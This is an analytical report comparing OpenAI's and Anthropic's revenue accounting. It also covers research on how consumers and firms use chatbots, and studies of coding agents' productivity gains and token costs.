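Whether sales through partners explain the missing $20 billion depends on the partners' cut. Another headline from the outlet that published 董's article puts their cut of Anthropic's sales at 16 cents per dollar. At that rate, gross reporting would add less than $5 billion to OpenAI's run rate even if all $25 billion of its business sales went through partners. But Microsoft may keep much more. If it kept 80 cents of each dollar, $25 billion of sales would appear in OpenAI's books as $5 billion of revenue,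 and Microsoft's share would be the missing $20 billion.

Gross figures would also help explain Friar's statements in the summer. Mills reported growth of more than 70% since the start of the quarter, which implies a run rate of about $41 billion at that point. Subtracting the $21 billion of consumer sales worked out above leaves $20 billion for business, close to the even split Friar described for mid-year.

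The consumer figures, however, don't agree. Mills also reported that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. By Friar's growth rate, it added about $4 billion to its consumer run rate that quarter. In 2025 the total run rate rose from $6 billion to $20 billion, by Sacra's figures, while the consumer share fell from about 75% to 60%, so the consumer run rate rose by more than $7 billion. Gross reporting can't explain the gap, because individuals rarely buy ChatGPT through a cloud provider.

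Somebody may have reported a forecast as a current figure. 董 reports that in October OpenAI expected to approach or exceed $70 billion by the end of the year. Gross reporting probably explains part of the $20 billion and a forecast the rest, but it is impossible to say how much each explains without the terms of OpenAI's partner contracts.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same basis

According to 董, investors who tried to restate one company's revenue using the other's method concluded that they didn't have enough information. An exact conversion isn't possible, but a rough one is enough to show which company is larger.

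Converting Anthropic's revenue to net reporting only requires subtracting the partners' cut. The source quoted by Axios put that cut at 6–10% of Anthropic's revenue. The 16-cent figure is consistent with this range if it applies only to cloud sales, which are 48% of revenue, because 16% of 48% is about 8%. Anthropic's net revenue in the third quarter was therefore between $15.3 billion and $16.0 billion. Converting OpenAI's revenue to gross reporting is more speculative. If the whole $20 billion gap in the run rate were the partners' cut, OpenAI's quarterly revenue would rise by 40%, to $14 billion.

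| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| As each company counts it | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Both net | $10.0 billion | $15.3–16.0 billion |
| Both gross | $10.0–14.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Business revenue only, net | $5–6 billion | at least $11 billion |

Anthropic is larger in every row. Customers spending over $100,000 a year provided 74% of its revenue in the year to September. The last row assumes the same share for the third quarter and subtracts the largest estimate of the partners' cut. Anthropic sells about twice as much to organisations as OpenAI does, but OpenAI makes up some of the difference by selling to consumers.

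Totals for the two companies have the same problem. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, puts their combined run rate at $105 billion in August, adding Anthropic's gross $65 billion to OpenAI's net $40 billion. Restating Anthropic's figure as net would lower the total by between $4 billion and $6.5 billion, too little to change the newsletter's conclusion that the two companies are growing faster than almost any company of their size has before.

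### Flat sales in the autumn

OpenAI's growth then stopped, at least for a while. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The target must have been about $62 billion. Insiders blamed the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 models and said that existing customers hadn't increased their spending, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

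OpenAI replied that its business run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast. The doubling happened before the stall, so it doesn't contradict the report. Advertising could also grow fast while the total stayed roughly flat, because doubling a $1 billion business would add only 2% to the total.

The stall will not show in recognised revenue for some months. At a steady annual run rate of $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, even though sales would not have grown since September. That would bring revenue for 2026 to $34.9 billion, almost exactly the $35 billion that OpenAI was expecting in October, according to 董. If sales stay flat, the slowdown will show in 2027, when OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public.

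### What a free audience brings in

In a 3 December memo, Brockman told staff that OpenAI's main measure would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Time-discounted revenue is expected future revenue, reduced according to how long OpenAI must wait for it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 expected in two years counts as $83 today. Brockman described weekly users as one of several "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". He also said that most projects should look about six months ahead.

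The memo can easily be read as an admission that consumers are a poor source of income. Weekly users grew by only a ninth between February and July, while annualised revenue doubled between the end of 2025 and July, so a larger audience contributed little to revenue growth. Most users pay nothing, and ads bring in very little per user. Dina reports that OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Free users must account for some of that loss, though research and development may account for much more.

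The opposite reading is that free users are an investment that has only begun to produce revenue. A growing share of users subscribe, and people who know ChatGPT from home may ask for it at work, as Anthropic says happened with Claude. OpenAI still plans to increase weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of the memo. Discounted revenue can also include free users, since the ads they will see next year have some value today. But a six-month horizon favours selling another coding contract over building an advertising business that may take years.

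There is fairly good evidence that free users become subscribers, but little so far that they are valuable as an audience for advertising. The case that a company needs a mass audience to sell to businesses looks weak. Anthropic has a far smaller public following than OpenAI but earns about twice as much from organisations, and the products Friar credited for OpenAI's growth are mostly tools for programmers, security teams and other specialists.

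Friar said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's Azure cloud had held it back from selling through other cloud providers, and that Anthropic's success had shown her how powerful such sales could be. She expects them to be a strong source of growth in 2027. These sales need not depend on ChatGPT's free users, since a company can buy OpenAI's models through a cloud provider even if its staff have never used ChatGPT.

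## What people and firms use AI for, and how use differs from revenue

Most of what individuals ask ChatGPT is unrelated to work. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Harvard, tracked use of the chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025 and classified a representative sample of conversations. They studied only consumer plans, so their figures exclude use on accounts bought by an employer.

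### Work and private use on personal accounts

Software removed personal details from the messages, and a language model labelled each one. The researchers worked with the labels, and none of them read the messages. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) contains the prompts for a classifier of this kind. The model is given a message and the ones before it, and outputs 1 if the message is probably part of someone's work ("rewrite this HR complaint") or 0 if it probably isn't ("does ice reduce pimples?").

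The label of work or non-work is a guess based on the text of the request. A request to translate a paragraph, for example, could be for a job or for a letter to a cousin. Homework is presumably labeled non-work, so that category includes a lot of studying.

The non-work share of ChatGPT use rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, which puts the sample at more than 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that work messages also increased, more than threefold, while non-work messages increased about eightfold. For every 100 messages in June 2024, there were therefore about 580 a year later, with work messages rising from 47 to nearly 160.

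Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that the work share of consumer ChatGPT messages fell more because existing users changed their habits than because new users had different ones. Some of those existing users may have moved their work to another account. When a firm buys ChatGPT Enterprise for its marketing department, the department's messages disappear from the consumer data, and the non-work share rises even if everyone goes on asking the same questions.

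*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for company accounts, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of the increase came from firms that were already customers in June 2025.

OpenAI has continued the consumer series. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share fell steadily up to December 2025, based on 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the split between work and personal use stayed in line with past trends in the first quarter. The newest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 but still covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

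People mostly ask for help with everyday problems and with text. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages in the 2025 study, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3% and programming only about 4%. Writing was the most common use at work, and most of those requests were to edit, criticise or translate text the user already had.

People also ask for different kinds of help at work than outside it. OpenAI separates "asking", where the user wants information or advice, from "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that "doing" is more than twice as likely at work. A finished document is easier to value than an answer to a question, which is one reason the benefits of private use are hard to measure.

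The 27% work share is a global average, and the share varies by country. A study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), put work at only 18.5% in its Indian sample, which was young and included many students. Personal use was gaining share in all four countries, but the work share in India, Nigeria and Pakistan had hardly changed since mid-2024, so the share of coursework there must have fallen.

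### Chat accounts that employers provide

People use a chatbot very differently when their employer supplies it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software that can access a company's files and emails. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that 82–89% of use of Copilot's chat window is for work and about 10% is personal. They work at Microsoft and, like OpenAI's researchers, relied on automatic classification.

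What people do with Copilot looks much like what they do on ChatGPT's consumer plans. In a sample of 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, finding information and improving existing text made up almost 60%, and editing alone made up nearly a quarter. Copilot users asked more often for analysis, technical help and facts about their own company, while ChatGPT users did more brainstorming.

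People use ChatGPT Enterprise for a similar spread of office tasks. In a typical week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work, according to TechInformed's account of the study by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues. Early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff. A firm that pays the same for every seat therefore gets far more use from some seats than others, though a few messages from a director could be worth more than hundreds from a trainee.

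Even employer-controlled use doesn't always bring in extra revenue. The Copilot sample includes both free and paid users, and their prompts count equally.

### Delegated and joint work on Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic publishes every few months, compares use of its chat product, Claude.ai, with use of its API. Anthropic describes the Claude.ai data as capturing consumers and the API data as mostly capturing businesses. To produce the figures, Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the purpose was work, study or personal.

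The index sorts conversations into five types under two headings, automation and augmentation. Automation covers "directive" requests, where the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document"), and "feedback loops", where the user sends back the result with a short correction. Augmentation covers working with Claude over several turns, asking it to check the user's own work, and asking it to explain something. The boundary between the two isn't sharp. Someone who asks for an email and then a more casual version counts as automating, but a few more rounds of changes might look like joint work.

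In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic classed 77% of business use of the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. Some gap is expected because a person takes part in each chat, while a program calling the API may process thousands of invoices with nobody watching.

That 77% is now out of date. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 edition, reported that automation had fallen sharply in the API data, although directive requests still made up a far larger share of API work than of chat. The sample contained a million conversations from Claude.ai and the API from one week in February.

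Coding was the top use among both API customers and chat users in 2025. Apart from coding, API customers did more office administration, while chat users did more writing and education. By February 2026, tasks from computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, but that share had been shrinking as programmers moved to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API sample. Sales outreach, such as researching prospects and drafting cold emails, and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API work in three months.

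Personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% of conversations in November to 42% in February, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, so work stayed at about 46%. Anthropic links the changes partly to school holidays and partly to an influx of casual users, many of whom joined after its Super Bowl advertisements.

The latest edition, from June 2026, instead measures delegation by rating how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt.

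This suggests that the product strongly affects how people divide the work with AI. It is weaker evidence of how much time they save, because a writer may go through thirteen rounds out of care for the text, and the person who sent a single prompt may have spent an hour correcting the result.

The API figures can also count one programmer's afternoon dozens of times, because Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, which the index labels as separate tasks. The index covers only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly, so it omits Claude sold through Amazon's and Google's clouds, even though cloud providers bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue. Large companies that buy through an existing cloud contract may use Claude quite differently from the start-ups and developers that buy directly from Anthropic.

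### Messages, conversations and tokens

Coding's share of AI use varies with the company and with what is counted. It was about 4% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans and roughly a third of conversations on Claude.ai. *Enterprise signals* (OpenAI, 2026) finds that Codex generated 64% of output tokens among OpenAI's enterprise customers in June 2026. Not all of that was code, but coding and operating computer systems made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT in the same firms.

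Tokens are the closest of the three units to revenue, because vendors bill metered use by the token. In the June edition of Anthropic's index, a conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. The app conversation therefore uses at least fifteen times as many tokens as the explanation, though each counts as one conversation.

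More valuable work also tends to use more tokens, but the correlation is loose. Conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. But conversations about pharmacists' work use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' work, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A pharmacist's quick check on a drug interaction could be very valuable even though it costs almost nothing.

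OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each describe their own customers. Outsiders can download some of the totals but can't check the labels against the transcripts. The companies also have an interest in making their products look useful at work, though OpenAI has repeatedly reported that work makes up a falling share of use, which doesn't help it sell to employers. The larger problem is that no company's customers represent AI users in general. Treating Claude's users as typical, for example, would greatly overstate how many people use AI to write code.

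### Paid work on personal accounts

People use ChatGPT's consumer plans heavily for work. In mid-2025 users sent about 18 billion messages a week. If 27% were for work, that was nearly 5 billion, or about seven for each of the 700 million users. Some came from self-employed people using personal accounts for their business, but even if they sent half, employees would have sent more than 2 billion work messages a week from accounts their employers didn't provide.

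In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 Work Trend Index survey of 31,000 knowledge workers, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI tools to companies, so it had a reason to publicise the result. The share is probably lower now, because company licences have grown considerably since the survey.

Suppose a bookkeeper saves two hours a week by drafting client letters with ChatGPT's free plan. The employer may get two more hours of bookkeeping without paying for the tool, while OpenAI earns at most a little from ads. If the bookkeeper pays $20 a month for Plus, OpenAI records it as consumer revenue, even though the employer benefits.

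If the employer then buys a Business seat for $25, OpenAI's business revenue rises by $25 a month and its consumer revenue falls by $20, but the letters and the two hours stay the same. Business revenue can therefore grow without any new gain to business, because part of the growth comes from employers paying for use that workers previously paid for themselves.

As with Claude, people who used personal ChatGPT accounts for work often persuaded their companies to buy enterprise accounts, according to Axios. Axios says a falling share of work use on consumer plans could cut off this source of new business customers, but the share could equally be falling because many of these users have already moved to enterprise accounts.

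### Business use that brings developers little revenue

Firms can also use AI heavily without paying its developer, by running an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

The Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating the spread of Chinese open-weight AI models. Their November 2026 report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concluded that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were increasingly adopting these models because they cost little, were easy to customise and performed almost as well as the best American systems. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb,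 the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen for customer service, The Information reported. Airbnb also used OpenAI's newest models for the same assistant, but Chesky said faster, cheaper models suited many queries better.

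Alibaba's lost revenue may be smaller than one would expect from 80,000 exchanges a day. If each exchange takes 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the assistant would cost about $880,000 a year on GPT-6.1 Sol at OpenAI's October prices, or about $44,000 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A few hundred programmers using coding agents could easily cost more. Routine customer service would therefore bring a developer little revenue even if no free model existed.

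Airbnb still pays to use AI, but it pays companies other than the model's developer. A firm that runs an open-weight model needs engineers to adapt it and computing power, either from a hosting company or on its own machines. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said the hardware for a local system costs about $30,000 and that firms accept the expense because their data never leaves the building. This spending counts as revenue for chip makers and cloud companies, not for AI developers.

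The chairmen want to restrict these models, which is a reason for some caution about their account of how widely the models are used. They had company documents for the three firms, which they call illustrative, and they acknowledge that much of the wider use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from. Developers' revenue therefore leaves out an unknown amount of business use.

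This kind of use may not stay free. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Airbnb had to pay for Qwen, Alibaba's business revenue would rise even though Airbnb's guests would get the same answers.

### Payer and purpose

The table separates who pays for AI from what it is used for. Free accounts are under "individual", though only advertisers pay for them. Open-weight models that a firm runs itself belong in the first row, but none of the sources listed there covers them, because their traffic never reaches a vendor.

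| Payer | Purpose | Example | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Work | A bank analyst edits a memo in Copilot | Counts and colleagues; Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues; Anthropic's API data |
| Firm | Private | The same analyst asks Copilot what to pack for a holiday | Counts and colleagues (about 10% of use) |
| Individual | Work | A bookkeeper drafts client letters on ChatGPT Plus | Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (27% of messages) |
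| Individual | Private | A parent asks ChatGPT Go for a recipe | Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (73% of messages, including study) |

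## Coding agents: what firms spend and what they gain

Coding agents account for most of the text that OpenAI's models generate for enterprise customers and for the highest spending per user at Anthropic. The effect of this spending on software output is easier to study than the effect of AI on most office work, because programming tools record nearly everything programmers do. Even so, estimates range from a 19% slowdown to a tripling of output among one company's heaviest users.

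### Why coding uses so many tokens

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a booking site that shows some customers the wrong date. The agent searches the repository, the folder that holds the project's code, and reads the files that deal with dates. It edits one of them and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. Each step is a separate call to the model, and *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that each call includes the whole conversation so far.

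Because an agent rereads the whole conversation at each step, the number of tokens it reads grows quickly. If the conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 5,000, an agent that takes 20 steps reads 1.15 million tokens, although the conversation only reaches about 110,000. A job of 40 steps takes 4.3 million, nearly four times as many. At $2 per million input tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol, the reading alone would cost $2.30 for the shorter job and $8.60 for the longer one. Vendors usually charge less for text the model has recently processed, a practice called caching, but the agent still reads the same number of tokens.

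*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that a coding task done by an agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding question in a chat. Token use also varies widely between problems, which makes the bill hard to predict. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that, in a system of several cooperating agents, reviewing the code used more tokens than any other stage, including writing the first version.

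Programming suits this kind of trial and error because a computer can check much of the work by running it. A failed test reveals a problem within minutes, whereas an agent drafting a marketing plan gets no feedback until a person reads it. But tests cover only what somebody thought to check, and a change can pass them all even if nobody needed it.

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews and merges into the project. Companies log these requests automatically, so most studies count them. Mert Demirer, an MIT economist who has worked with such logs, told MIT Sloan that the daily output of managers or salespeople is much harder to measure.

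### Early trials

The first widely used coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reported a speed gain of about 21% in a later trial inside a large company.

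Both trials measured speed on tasks the researchers had chosen. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) instead covers the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group of developers before the rest. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, and less experienced developers gained the most.

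The 95% confidence interval is wide for such a large sample, at about 6% to 46%. One reason is that developers' output varies greatly from week to week. At Microsoft, they completed a pull request in only 37% of weeks. Another is that few developers tried the tool at first. Only 8.5% of those offered Copilot had signed up two weeks into the Microsoft experiment, so the two groups were still working in almost the same way.

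The best-known negative result comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, which was usually the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

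The results of this trial and of the experiments at the three companies can both be right. METR's developers knew their code so well that the AI could help them less, and they were much more experienced than the beginners who gained most from Copilot. The trial had only 16 developers, so its estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a range of 2% to 39%. The finding that has held up best is the gap between how fast developers thought they worked with AI and how fast they actually worked. This gap is a reason to doubt surveys such as the one in *Evolving with AI* (2026), in which 82% of respondents said that AI tools had made them more productive.

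### METR's second trial

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

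METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't help with the other seven. AI would save 15 of the 100 hours. But if the developer submits only those other seven tasks to the trial, the trial will show no saving.

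METR also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* treated developers' refusal of paid work that required coding by hand as a sign of dependence on tools that may make people slower. But the slowdown it relied on came from early-2025 models. The refusals suggest that these developers find AI valuable, though part of that value may be that it makes the work more pleasant. Similar developers had misjudged AI's effect on their speed a year earlier.

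Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure, because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. For example, a researcher might have an agent build a dashboard in half an hour that would take two days by hand. If nobody would have spent two days on the dashboard, it is worth less than two days' pay.

### What company records show

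Studies that use company records avoid the problem of refusals because they follow people doing their normal jobs. Their drawback is that developers choose whether to use the tools. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. They used the output of engineers who had tried neither agent to predict what early users would have produced without the agents. The early users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

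Microsoft's engineers already had the older Copilot tools, so this gain came on top of whatever those tools provided. It lasted through the end of the four months. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the researchers compared weeks for the same engineer, they found 15% more merged pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. Heavy use may not cause the difference, because an engineer may both use the agent more and merge more pull requests in a week of routine coding than in a week of planning.

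The study also found a larger gain for Copilot CLI (25%) than for Claude Code (11%). This is weak evidence about which tool is better, because different engineers used the two tools. All three authors also work for Microsoft, as they disclose. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, and soon after the study it told most of its engineers that they would lose their Claude Code licences.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its technology chief told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company set no limit on AI spending. The average rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

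AI may not account for all of that. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated the gain from AI at about 46%. Two other methods gave much smaller estimates, of roughly 14% to 18%, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers think those methods miss gains that build up with use, but the estimates differ enough that the size of the gain remains uncertain.

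The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects, so a young software company may gain much more from the same tool than a bank with decades of old code.

A target gives people a reason to split one change into two, so the researchers checked for this. The median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

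Spending on Claude Code rose even faster than output, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from about $1.60 to $19 per pull request. If AI raised output by 46%, about 14 of each developer's 44 pull requests in April would not have existed without it, and each of those cost about $61 in tokens. If AI raised output by 14%, only five or six were extra, and each cost nearly $160.

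Neither figure includes the time colleagues spent reviewing code. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped by checking less of the code by hand. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests by the end, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered most of the rest. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer than comparable ones to go from first draft to merge.

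The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. Slower damage is harder to detect, because code that works today may be difficult to change next year. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which being merged was a weak indicator of the quality of the resulting code. The Microsoft study has the same gap, and neither study measured whether customers got better software.

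### Paying for a stronger model

A firm that already uses agents also has to decide how much to pay for the newest model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses the temporary withdrawal of one model to test what an upgrade adds. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government export order forced the company to withdraw it for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80% for Fable 5.

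Hua tracked 297 Fable 5 users on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Developers who upgraded to other new Claude models during 2026 merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't upgrade, but the uncertainty interval ran from 5% fewer to 10% more.

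The share of pull requests merged could hardly have risen, because developers were already merging about 95% of them before they upgraded. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own work themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in this data therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied. The weekly count is a better measure because it has no ceiling. The possible 10% gain in that count would be worth $1,600 a month for a developer who costs $16,000 a month, so an upgrade could pay for itself even if a study of this size couldn't detect the effect.

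Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents jobs the older model could already do. If so, a firm could use a cheaper model for most work and lose little, at least until its developers learn to delegate harder jobs.

### Code volume and useful output

Anthropic reports much larger numbers for its own engineers. Claude now writes about 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). According to Anthropic's prospectus, the model accounted for over 90% of all the company's code contributions in September 2026. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

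The amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce doesn't show that they are 45 times as productive. A programmer may fix a fault by deleting 40 lines, while an agent works around the same fault by adding 600. The agent has written far more code, but the company then has to maintain it. Agents also make it easy to write tests, internal tools and experiments that people used to skip. Some of this code is useful, but it is likely to be worth less per line than the code engineers used to write by hand, because they did the most valuable work first.

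Claude's 90% share of the code also overstates its share of the job, because engineers still decide what to build, divide the work, and judge the result. Hua cites a December 2025 Anthropic survey in which more than half of 132 engineers and researchers said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. The share they can hand over has probably risen since.

Revenue per employee is a rough check on these figures. GeekPark reports that Anthropic's rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. That increase is nearly fivefold, far short of a factor of 45, and much of it must reflect demand for the models and the computing capacity to serve them. Faster engineering may have helped create that demand, but the accounts can't show how much.

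*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) rejects the amount of generated code as a measure of success and suggests others, including the time from request to delivery, the defect rate and how easy the code is to maintain. The number of pull requests is a better measure than lines of code because a person has usually decided that each change is finished, but it is worse than the suggested measures because a typo fix and a new payment system each count as one.

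### When $1,500 a month pays for itself

The top 5% of Claude Code users on Anthropic's Enterprise plans cost their employers up to about $1,500 a month. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the developer costs. The table assumes 160 working hours a month and values output at what the firm pays for it. It uses METR's two pay rates and a figure between them as the full hourly cost of a developer. The last column adds five hours a month of extra review by a colleague who costs the same.

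| Developer's cost per hour | Developer's cost per month | Gain that covers the fee | Gain that also covers extra review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $8,000 | 18.8% | 21.9% |
| $100 | $16,000 | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| $150 | $24,000 | 6.3% | 9.4% |

For a developer who costs $100 an hour, the agent must add as much useful work as the developer would do in 15 hours to cover its fee. Because the fee is the same everywhere, agents are harder to justify where programmers' wages are lower. For a developer who costs $15 an hour, output would have to rise by 62.5%.

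The 24% gain at Microsoft would easily cover $1,500 for a $100-an-hour developer if the extra pull requests were as useful as the others. To break even, they would need to be worth only about 40% of an average one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a gain of just over 5% would cover the $856 monthly bill, and even their lowest estimate is well above that. On this evidence, moderate spending on coding agents probably pays for itself at software companies, even after some allowance for review.

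That conclusion depends on the firm having a use for more software. If it does, and the software brings in much more than it costs to write, the break-even is lower.

Some token spending can also be wasteful even when the total gain exceeds the total cost. Suppose the first $500 of tokens raises the output of a developer who costs $16,000 by 15%, worth $2,400, and the next $1,000 raises it by another 3%, worth $480. The firm spends $1,500 and gains $2,880, but it would be $520 better off if it stopped at $500. A spending cap can therefore make sense even at a firm where agents pay for themselves.

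### The reaction against token bills

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies treated high token use as a sign of a good employee. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens. By the arithmetic above, that engineer's output would have to rise by half to cover the bill. Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, so Huang had a financial interest in recommending heavy use.

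Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded staff for using tokens, even when their agents repeated work without making progress. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a *Fortune* report that Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user's share could have cost $1.4 million. That estimate applies a single price to every token. Agents mostly reread earlier text, which is cheaper with caching, so the real cost may have been much lower.

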